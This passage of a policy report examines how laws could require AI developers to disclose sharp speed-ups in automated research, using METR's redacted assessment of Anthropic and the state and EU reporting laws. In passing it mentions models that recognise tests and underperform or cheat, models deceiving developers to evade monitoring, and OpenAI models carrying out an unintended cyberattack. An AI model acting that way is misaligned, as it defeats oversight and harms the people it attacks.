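Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR wrote that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

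The terms may have improved since the spring. For the May review, Anthropic had a general veto over publication but did not use it, and it made no redactions. METR said then that it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions.

The missing material included Anthropic's forecasts for future models and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could say publicly that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but it could not say why. METR's reasons for thinking that AI was behind most of the continuing speed-up were also missing, according to Cotra, who did not see the unredacted version. The 80% figure is therefore the hardest for readers to check, and it bears directly on whether Anthropic has met its threshold.

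Anthropic said it had cut confidential material that might help its competitors move faster. This is a serious reason, because a rival that learned which stages of research AI speeds up most, or which obstacles Anthropic had already got past, could copy the approach and speed up the race. It is also a convenient reason for a company that was about to sell shares. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous to publish, and METR's table describes the kinds of evidence, not what the evidence showed.

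Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR more cautiously says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Mowshowitz also supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would give officials the evidence without revealing it to rivals, but judging from METR's experience, officials might read all of it and still not know whether progress had doubled in speed.

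### Cotra's reading and Anthropic's answers

The day after METR published, Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold. She thought METR's findings met both conditions of the rate test, that progress had doubled in speed and that AI was a plausible cause. She called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years.

Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about METR's findings. It first responded in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November. The company did not believe this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also said the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's whole research staff, and promised to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration.

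Anthropic gave its second answer on 10 November, in the third version of the prospectus. It said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It also dropped the sentence saying it had not designated any current model.

Zinner argues that both documents can be true, because one assesses a single model and the other assesses where the company's research is heading. The policy allows for this because it counts an expected doubling as well as one that has already happened. Anthropic also says in the prospectus that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators.

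Cotra and Anthropic reached the same verdict four days apart, but for different reasons. She relied largely on measured progress over the past year, which outsiders can at least argue about. Anthropic relied on forecasts that it had redacted from METR's assessment. The prospectus does not identify the future models or give the size or timing of the expected acceleration. A determination based on forecasts gives earlier warning than one based on measurements, but outsiders cannot check it until the forecasts have come true or failed.

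The practical effect of the determination is also unclear. Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and evaluating the implications. Its policy requires outside review of a risk report that has important redactions and covers a model past the threshold. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold only because of models it expects to have, it could argue that no existing model triggers this requirement.

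In August, Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a developer whose model technically crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. Anthropic had not changed its threshold as of 2 December, when its policy page still listed the July version as the latest. But as of 12 November, Zinner had found no announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on that page, so people who did not read the amended prospectus could easily have missed it.

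Later in November Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve, but by early December the company had apparently not released the forecasts behind its determination. The evidence in METR's 20 November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, comes from public models, so it cannot settle a question about Anthropic's future ones.

### Why a factor of 2 did not settle it

Whether Anthropic met its threshold still depends on small differences in interpretation, although the threshold looks precise and the company had revised it twice in 2026 to make it clearer.

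The result depends partly on the baseline. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to Anthropic's fastest extended progress without significant help from AI. If that progress was 10% faster than METR's baseline, the factor of 1.9 falls to 1.7. If coding agents were already helping during 2025, and progress without them would have been 10% slower than METR's baseline, the factor rises to 2.1.

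Another question is how to count AI's contribution. If METR's 1.9 is right and AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, then AI supplied 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and other causes supplied 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would now be moving at 1.18 times the old rate, so AI has made it only about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 ÷ 1.18). The policy also asks for a comparison with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If that means the rate it would have today, and AI's share stayed at 80%, the overall factor would have to reach about 2.7 before AI's contribution amounted to a doubling. That is within the range METR considers possible, but well above its main estimate.

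Anthropic probably did not intend this strict reading. The policy separately requires that AI plausibly caused a "substantial part" of the doubling, which would be a strange requirement if AI had to have caused all of it. But both readings are defensible, so a company could use the strict one to deny crossing the threshold while a critic used the looser one to argue that it had.

Better access would have helped with part of the dispute. Readers of the private August report knew, unlike readers of the public one, that the estimate was close to 2. But even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who had the fullest view of the mid-July models could reach only a tentative answer. They lacked a fixed baseline, an agreed index and a rule for dividing credit between AI and everything else, and more internal data would not have provided these.

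## Choosing a trigger that a law could use

Anthropic and METR could leave the answer uncertain because no reporting deadline depended on it. A legal duty needs a date on which the clock starts, and a developer, a regulator and a court should all be able to work out the same date from the same facts. An acceleration factor is only one possible trigger. The main candidates are:

| Trigger | What starts the clock | What it misses | What it catches wrongly | How a developer could game it |
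|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A training run passes a set number of calculations | Better software, added tools, more computing at the time of use | Large but ordinary models | Split a run, or train a small model on a large one's outputs |
| Test score | A model reaches a set score | Skills outside the test, and gains once scores near the maximum | Heavy practice on similar tasks | Test late, or with few tools and little computing |
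| Acceleration factor | Progress over a set period exceeds a multiple of the baseline | Fast but steady growth | Recovery from a slump, or extra chips | Choose a fast baseline or a slow index |
| Share of research done by AI | AI's share passes a set percentage | Breakthroughs from a small share of the work | Routine work that changes little | Keep a person nominally in charge of each task |
| Material change | The developer makes or learns of an important change | A long run of small changes | Ordinary upgrades that cautious lawyers report | Divide one change into many |
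| Officer's judgment | A named officer concludes that a sharp gain has happened or soon will | Anything the officer does not hear about | Honest mistakes and overstated forecasts | Avoid asking, or avoid writing down the answer |

A developer can date the triggers near the top of the table quite precisely, but those triggers are only loosely related to a sharp gain. Triggers based on material change or an officer's judgment come closer to what a regulator wants to know, but are easier to dispute.

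### Training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer's chips perform to train a model. The developer knows the figure before the run starts, and chip and electricity records would help an inspector check it. Laws already use compute thresholds to define which developers they cover.

A compute limit is a poor signal of a sharp gain because it doesn't measure improvements in software. Suppose better methods triple the efficiency of training each year. In two years, Larkfield could match today's best model with a ninth of the computing power, and a limit set just below today's largest run would not apply. If AI agents found three years' worth of improvements in one, the run could be even smaller, so successful automation would make the limit less likely to trigger disclosure.

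The training-compute limit also doesn't count added tools, such as those the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote for itself, or extra computing power used when the model runs. Developers can let a model reason for longer, run many copies at once, or have it attempt a problem repeatedly and keep the best answer. If a model solves a research task on 10% of attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution, at least one of 20 independent attempts will succeed about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real attempts tend to fail in similar ways, so the true gain is smaller, but it requires no additional training compute.

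A fixed compute limit covers more and more ordinary models over time. If the largest training runs triple in size each year, a limit that only the largest run reaches today will in two years cover runs a ninth the size of the largest. Compute is useful for deciding which companies a law covers, but it should not start the disclosure period by itself.

### Test scores

A test score can reflect gains from any source, provided the developer tests the model with its best tools and a realistic budget. An agent's performance changes with the money spent on each task, a problem Tom Cunningham examined for METR in a survey of ways to compare agents. Larkfield's model might score 40% at $1 a task and 70% at $100, so a law with a threshold of 60% would need to specify the budget. It would also need to set a deadline for the test, or Larkfield could put it off.

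Tests also become less useful as scores approach 100%. Under a common statistical model of test-taking, an improvement that raises a score from 50% to 73% would raise a score of 95% only to 98%. A few faulty questions could hide that difference. A regulator therefore has to replace tests regularly, and a new test can change the measured pace of progress.

This happened with METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that a model can complete about half the time. METR used to estimate that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. For its 2026 update, it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimates of the rate of progress rose sharply. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts the current rate at about tenfold a year. A law that relied on such a test should require developers to rescore their older models whenever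 the tasks change, because otherwise a change in the test could look like faster progress.

Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it. If a model performs below its ability, a low score doesn't show that it lacks the capability. A model can also cheat by finding the answers, and score well without having the skill. Records of real work inside the company would be a useful second source of evidence, because models are less likely to treat ordinary work as a test.

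### Acceleration factors and AI's share of research

An acceleration factor fits the purpose of the duty best, but its value depends on when the analyst thinks the faster trend began. In its documentation for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave a factor of 1.86 if the trend began with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6.

The choice of index can also affect whether a speed-up appears. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking showed its Mythos models on a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A law would need to name an index, or at least require developers to report on one they do not control.

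A drafter also has to decide whether the baseline moves. If Larkfield doubles its speed this year and keeps up the new pace, its factor will fall back to 1 next year if the baseline is always the previous year. With a fixed baseline, its factor stays at 2, and Larkfield has nothing more to report unless the law sets further steps, such as 4 and 8. A fixed baseline with steps seems better, because a moving one would make a company that had doubled its speed look normal within a year.

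A trigger based on the share of research done by AI avoids the baseline problem, and Anthropic has published such a figure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that as of August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Claude is at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. If a law set the limit at 50%, Anthropic would be well below it if only work that Claude leads counted, but far above it if collaboration counted too.

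The share of work done by AI is also hard to convert into speed. By Amdahl's law, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast if AI did 26% of the work (1 ÷ 0.74), and at most ten times as fast if it did 90%. According to METR (2026), Anthropic's eightfold rise in code likewise implies a researcher speed-up of 2.3 to 2.9 times, depending on the economic model.

### Material change and an officer's judgment

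"Material" usually means important enough to affect a reasonable person's decision. A drafter would have to specify whose decision, because a gain that matters to an investor may not matter to an official responsible for public safety. The phrase has the advantage that it can cover kinds of progress nobody foresaw when the law was written.

The main weakness of a materiality trigger is that it can miss gradual change. Suppose an AI company's research gets 6% faster every month. Its lawyers could reasonably call each month's gain immaterial, but after a year research would be about twice as fast (1.06¹² ≈ 2.01). The law should therefore require the company to compare its current research speed with the speed at its last report, rather than with the previous month's.

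An officer making a judgment can consider things that no index measures, including forecasts. Anthropic's November determination was a judgment of this kind. But an officer who doesn't want to file a report can avoid making the judgment.

A drafter could make this harder by naming the officer, perhaps the chief scientist, and requiring a signed statement every quarter, even if nothing has happened. The statement would give the officer's estimate of the acceleration factor and the main evidence for and against it. The law should also cover what the officer ought to have known, and require research managers to pass on relevant results. Honest officers could still reach different conclusions from the same evidence, so a regulator should be slow to punish a wrong judgment, but much quicker to act if a statement is missing or misleading.

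### Model, system or company

Lawmakers also have to choose whether the duty attaches to a model (a particular set of weights), a system (a model with the software and tools around it), or the whole company.

A reporting rule based on new models is hard to apply when a developer updates its model continually. Suppose Larkfield adjusts its best model's weights every Friday and gains just under half a point on the index each time. No single version looks like a new model, but after six months the score has risen 12 points. Larkfield would never have to report this gain if only a fresh pretraining run counted as a new model, and it would have to send 52 notices a year if every change to the weights counted. A better rule would compare the current version with the one in the last report, and treat it as new once its score, running cost or permitted uses had changed by a set amount.

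That list should include cost because a cheaper model can speed up research without being more capable. If Larkfield builds a model that matches its predecessor's score at a tenth of the running cost, it can run ten times as many agents for the same money, but its capability index will not change.

Looking at one model at a time can also mislead. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 shortly after announcing Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's documentation, Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the company's earlier trend, and Mythos Preview was almost 6 points above. A notice about Opus 4.7 alone would have suggested nothing unusual was happening.

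A recent Anthropic pledge raises the same questions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a first voluntary step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research on more capable AI. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate. Whatever the length of the wait, someone has to decide whether a cheaper or more specialised model advances the frontier.

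The pledge also leaves older models in use. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waits of this kind in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 60-day wait after each new model delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect was small because research continued with the best model already in use, which was only slightly weaker. The forecast is speculative, but a reporting duty tied to new models would similarly miss the gains researchers can keep getting from an old model by improving the tools around it.

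A duty attached to systems would cover those tools. But a developer may have hundreds of agent setups, and an engineer can change one in an afternoon. Bodkin and colleagues faced a similar problem when they designed audits of whether researchers understand the work AI does for them. Their unit of audit is a "contribution", such as a completed experiment or a change to the training recipe. They define it by its purpose and effect, so hundreds of code changes or agent runs can count as one. A reporting law could group changes to systems in the same way.

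The company is probably the best unit for a rule about speed, because all its models, tools and chips contribute to its rate of progress. In November 2026, the determination in Anthropic's prospectus would have triggered a duty attached to the company, but a duty attached to Claude Mythos 5.2 would not have started. The rule would still need to cover subsidiaries and contractors, or a developer could avoid it by moving its fastest research to one of them.

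### How long a doubling takes to show

Even with an agreed unit and index, a developer cannot see a change of pace immediately. The following example uses assumed numbers.

Suppose a company's index has risen by 15 points a year for long enough that everyone accepts that rate, and then starts to rise by 30 points a year. The company finishes a new model every two months, with one finished just as the faster pace begins. Each model's score has a standard error of 2.5 points, meaning it is typically off by about that much.

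To estimate the new rate, an analyst fits a straight line through the scores. The standard error of the rate is 2.5 ÷ √Σ(*t* − *t̄*)², where *t* is the date of each model in years and *t̄* is the average of those dates. It shrinks quickly as models accumulate, because there are more scores and they cover a longer period:

| Models scored | Months since the speed-up | Standard error of the rate (points a year) | Size of the 15-point change, in standard errors |
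|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 10.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 8 | 4.7 | 3.2 |

Analysts usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they treat it as real. The company reaches that point with its fourth model, six months after its rate of progress doubled. By then it has gained 15 points, which would have taken a year at the old rate. Cutting the deadline for filing a notice from 30 days to four would bring the notice forward by 26 days, but it would not shorten the six months needed to detect the change.

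The real delay would probably be longer, because nobody knows the old rate exactly and an index lags behind the research. Cotra also argues that acceleration could compound very quickly, in which case the pace would keep rising while the company waited for its fourth score.

Making the tests more accurate would help more than running them more often. If the company halved the error in each score, the change would be 2.8 standard errors with three models, so four months would be enough. If it kept the same test but also scored a version of the model every month, it would save only about one month.

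### False alarms and missed gains

A legislator can get earlier notice by accepting weaker evidence, but more of the notices will then be false alarms. The same assumed numbers show how false alarms trade off against missed doublings, if errors in the scores follow a bell curve. A false alarm occurs when a company is still gaining 15 points a year but its measured gain is above the limit, and a missed doubling occurs when a company is gaining 30 but its measured gain is below the limit.

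| Models scored | False alarm, limit of 1.5 times | Missed doubling, limit of 1.5 times | False alarm, limit of 2 times | Missed doubling, limit of 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% | 24% | 8% | 50% |
| 4 | 13% | 13% | 1% | 50% |
| 5 | 6% | 6% | Under 0.1% | 50% |

With a limit of 2, the company misses a true doubling half the time, however many models it scores, because a true rate of exactly 2 is as likely to be measured below the limit as above it. A law meant to catch doublings should therefore set a lower limit. The percentages are for a single check, and a company that checks after every new model has several chances a year to raise a false alarm.

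One remedy is to have two triggers. A measured factor of 1.5 could require a short, confidential notice, and a factor of 2 could require a full report. After the notice, the company would have to run more accurate tests, which would shorten the wait for a firm answer.

Combining several indicators can reduce both false alarms and missed doublings. Suppose a regulator has three independent indicators, each as accurate as the index with four models and a limit of 1.5, which gives a false alarm 13% of the time and misses a doubling 13% of the time. If any two of the three are enough to trigger disclosure, both error rates fall to about 5%. Requiring all three would almost eliminate false alarms but miss about a third of doublings. The improvement would be smaller in practice because real indicators are not independent, since an index and a loss curve come from the same models.

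The indicators should therefore come from different parts of the company. Chan and colleagues suggest watching whether AI's role in high-stakes decisions and the defects found in AI-generated work rise together. That combination would be worrying even if capabilities were growing at the usual pace. Bodkin and colleagues object that such metrics don't specify a value at which someone must act. They propose that independent auditors ask researchers to explain selected work without AI help, and that development of that work stop if the researchers can't. A failed audit could also serve as a reporting trigger. It has a clear date and needs no baseline, although it measures lost understanding rather than how fast capabilities are growing.

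Another remedy is to require a notice whenever a company "cannot rule out" a doubling, which would shift the burden of uncertainty to the company. Anthropic conceded in its private August report that a factor above 2 was plausible, so this wording would probably have triggered a notice about three months before the company's determination in November.

This wording would cause many false alarms. Suppose a company may rule out a doubling only if its measured rate is so low that a company whose pace had really doubled would measure one that low only 5% of the time. A company whose pace had not changed would then have to send a notice at 28% of its checks with four models, and at 59% with three. A company that relied on saturated tests would have to send a notice every time, and officials would soon learn nothing from the notices. The wording would at least give developers a reason to build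 better tests. It is probably best suited to the early warning.

The simplest remedy is to drop the threshold and have every developer regularly report its raw figures. These would include index scores with dates and margins of error, training loss, computing power broken down by use, and AI's share of the work. A regulator could then choose its own baseline and redo the calculation when someone found a better method. OpenAI's loss record, for example, let outsiders see the possible slump before the speed-up, which they could not have seen from a notice saying only "seven times faster".

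Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect secrets, but they can accelerate even when no single company's growth has. In Todd's example, the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it had grown. A regulator looking for a sharp gain therefore needs separate figures for each company.

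Raw figures alone do not oblige anyone to act, and IFP makes a good case for keeping some thresholds. People who disagree about how far automation will go may still agree in advance on what should happen if it passes a certain point. They are less likely to agree once a particular company has passed it and has money at stake.

A sensible law would probably combine these remedies. Every covered developer would send the regulator its raw figures each month, and a named officer would sign a statement each quarter. A measured factor of 1.5, or the officer's judgment that a doubling was likely, would trigger a confidential notice. In the example with assumed numbers, the regulator would see each score within about a month and could start asking questions after the third model instead of the fourth.

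## What existing AI laws already require developers to report

No law in force in December 2026 requires a developer to report that its research has sped up. California and the European Union require reports on accidents, new models and certain dangers, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. These laws cover a sharp capability gain only if it also involves an accident, a new model or one of those dangers.

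### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

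According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, including developers based outside California. The law firm adds that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ calculations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Large developers have to publish two kinds of document. The first is a framework, similar to the safety policies developers already write, that describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from internal use. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The second is a transparency report, due when the company deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially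 modified version" of an old one. The report has to summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk. But "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a company can use a model internally for a year without having to publish a transparency report.

Companies choose their own thresholds, but California can fine a large developer that breaks the framework it publishes under SB 53. If a large developer promised in that framework to announce a doubling in the speed of research, the state could enforce the promise. Companies have little reason to make such a promise. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the new laws, has no risk tier for self-improvement.

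### What counts as an incident

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

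A critical safety incident is one of these events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

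Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

These duties apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. But only large developers face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a smaller company that did not report an incident would break the law without facing a fine under it.

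The Hugging Face break-in shows how narrow the definition is. OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack that nobody at the company intended, but KQED reported that the July incidents fell outside the reporting duty. No injuries were reported, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake.

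OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law and extend it to models still in training (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Even if legislators had passed these changes that month, an ordinary statute would not take effect until January 2027.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to report regularly on their internal use of frontier models, which is the closest any American law comes to the duty discussed here. They must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from that use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. Developers submit the summaries through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial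 Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The duty covers models that a company never intends to release, including research prototypes like the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

The word "any" weakens the duty considerably. A company must summarise the assessments it has made, but the duty doesn't directly require it to make one every quarter. The company's framework must describe how it assesses risks from internal use, and the company must follow that framework. If Larkfield's framework calls for an assessment whenever a new model starts doing research work, its summaries to California should cover each such model. If the framework calls for one assessment a year, three of the four quarterly summaries could be empty.

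The duty also covers only catastrophic risk as the law defines it. An acceleration factor belongs in the summary only if the company considers faster research a contributor to weapons, unsupervised crimes or loss of control in its assessment. Even then, the law requires no figures and sets no minimum length. A company could accurately summarize a 100-page assessment containing an estimate of 1.97 as "We assessed the risks from automated research and consider them low."

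SB 53 doesn't give the office a specific power to demand the full assessment. It also doesn't require officials to tell the public anything about the summaries. Starting in January 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents, but the report doesn't have to cover internal use.

Despite these weaknesses, the duty is useful because it creates a regular channel between developers and a government office. A missing summary is also easy to notice if the company has promised an assessment. A legislature could require reports of capability gains by adding index scores and computing power to the summary, without building a new reporting system.

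### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the law closer to California's. It adopted the same $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

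The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word as California does, but its reporting deadline is much shorter. A developer has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has, so it can't delay the deadline by avoiding a formal finding. California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room for argument about the start date.

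New York also requires developers to submit summaries every three months of the risk from internal use. A developer can ask for another schedule, but the new office that administers the law, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, must agree.

The office can also write regulations, and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. This is probably the easiest way for an American state to introduce a duty to report sharp gains, because it might not need a new statute. The law's examples are more modest, such as further information after an incident. A developer could also argue in court that the speed of its research is outside the law's purpose. But a broader reading is supported by the New York legislators' statement that they wanted reporting to help the government monitor the emergence of advanced capabilities that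 may threaten the public.

Illinois's SB 315 passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Its definitions again follow California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report an incident to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred. It also requires summaries of risk from internal use on the same default three-month schedule, unless the agency agrees to a different one.

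Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits and the duty to publish a framework start in 2028. An auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and can see unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

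The required audit covers the part of the law on the framework, the transparency reports and the internal-use summaries. An auditor could therefore compare what Larkfield told the state with Larkfield's own assessments. SB 53 gives California officials no specific power to do this. But auditors don't have to measure how fast Larkfield is progressing, and the required audit doesn't cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different part of the law.

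### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, based on its capabilities and reach.

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute condition, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so this notice can arrive months before release. It shows that a large model is coming, but doesn't have to include an acceleration factor or the share of the research done by AI. Providers also keep technical documentation on each model, including its design, training and computing power, and the Commission's AI Office can request it.

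The Act also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition covers much smaller accidents than the catastrophic-harm part of California's, because it has no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion. However, it doesn't cover a capability gain that has harmed nobody.

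These duties began to apply in August 2025, though providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

### The code of practice and its model reports

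The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

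Under that chapter, a developer gives the AI Office a safety framework, plus a model report for each model with systemic risk. Each report describes the model's capabilities, the risks the developer examined, the test results and safeguards, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report is due by the time the developer puts the model on the European market. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report.

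Unlike the state laws, the code explicitly mentions research automation. Its list of capabilities that may create systemic risk includes automating AI research and development and a model's ability to improve itself. Its description of loss-of-control risk also covers models that create or improve other AI systems on their own. A model report should therefore discuss these abilities where they contribute to a risk, but it assesses what the model can do, not whether the company's progress has doubled in speed.

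A company must also update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code's examples include material changes in capability from further training, extra tools or more computing power at the time of use. If a company deliberately changes a model, it must finish updating the report before offering the changed version on the market. For its most capable models, it must also submit an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

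This covers later improvements much better than a rule based only on training runs, but it may not cover internal models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. One of the Act's recitals states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but recitals explain the law and don't create duties. A developer that planned to release a model would have to notify the Commission early, while one that intended to keep its best model in-house permanently would have a strong argument that it owed no report.

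The main deadlines and penalties are:

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| Notice of a new model | Public report by release | Public report by release | Public report by release | Notice within two weeks of meeting the compute condition, and a model report by release |
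| Incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Every 3 months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every 3 months, or as agreed | Every 3 months, or as agreed | None |
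| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's shortest reporting deadline is two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model and ten days to report a death. The break-in at Hugging Face might have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, though it is uncertain whether the duty applies to an unreleased model.

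### The federal government

According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), companies have no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour or "alarming new capabilities" that have not yet caused concrete harm. Securities, consumer-protection and data-breach rules cover some AI incidents, but a company that notices something alarming in a test may have no clear obligation to make it public.

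In October 2023 US President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial preparedness, to order developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers had to tell the government about planned and ongoing training, how they protected model weights, and the results of safety tests, including tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalised it, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

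Biden's order would not have required developers to report an acceleration factor either. But its reporting requirements applied from the training stage and did not depend on an incident, so the federal government would have learned about internal models much earlier than it does now.

Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up voluntary checks before release. According to Crowell & Moring, the order didn't set a compute threshold and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers. Frontier developers also voluntarily let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, evaluate their models before release.

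Government officials can learn a lot this way, but outsiders can't easily tell what they asked for or what a company provided. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reports that in July 2026, technology companies and policy groups were worried about how little the government disclosed when it influenced model releases. Whitford expected the worries to continue because civilian and intelligence agencies did not seem to be coordinating. The practice also centres on releases, so it tells officials little about a capability gain in a model that stays inside the company.

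The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation, days before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. The order can't repeal state laws, but Congress can override them. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress turn the shared parts of the three state laws into a federal framework and then stop the states from regulating the same risks. As of early December, Congress does not appear to have done so.

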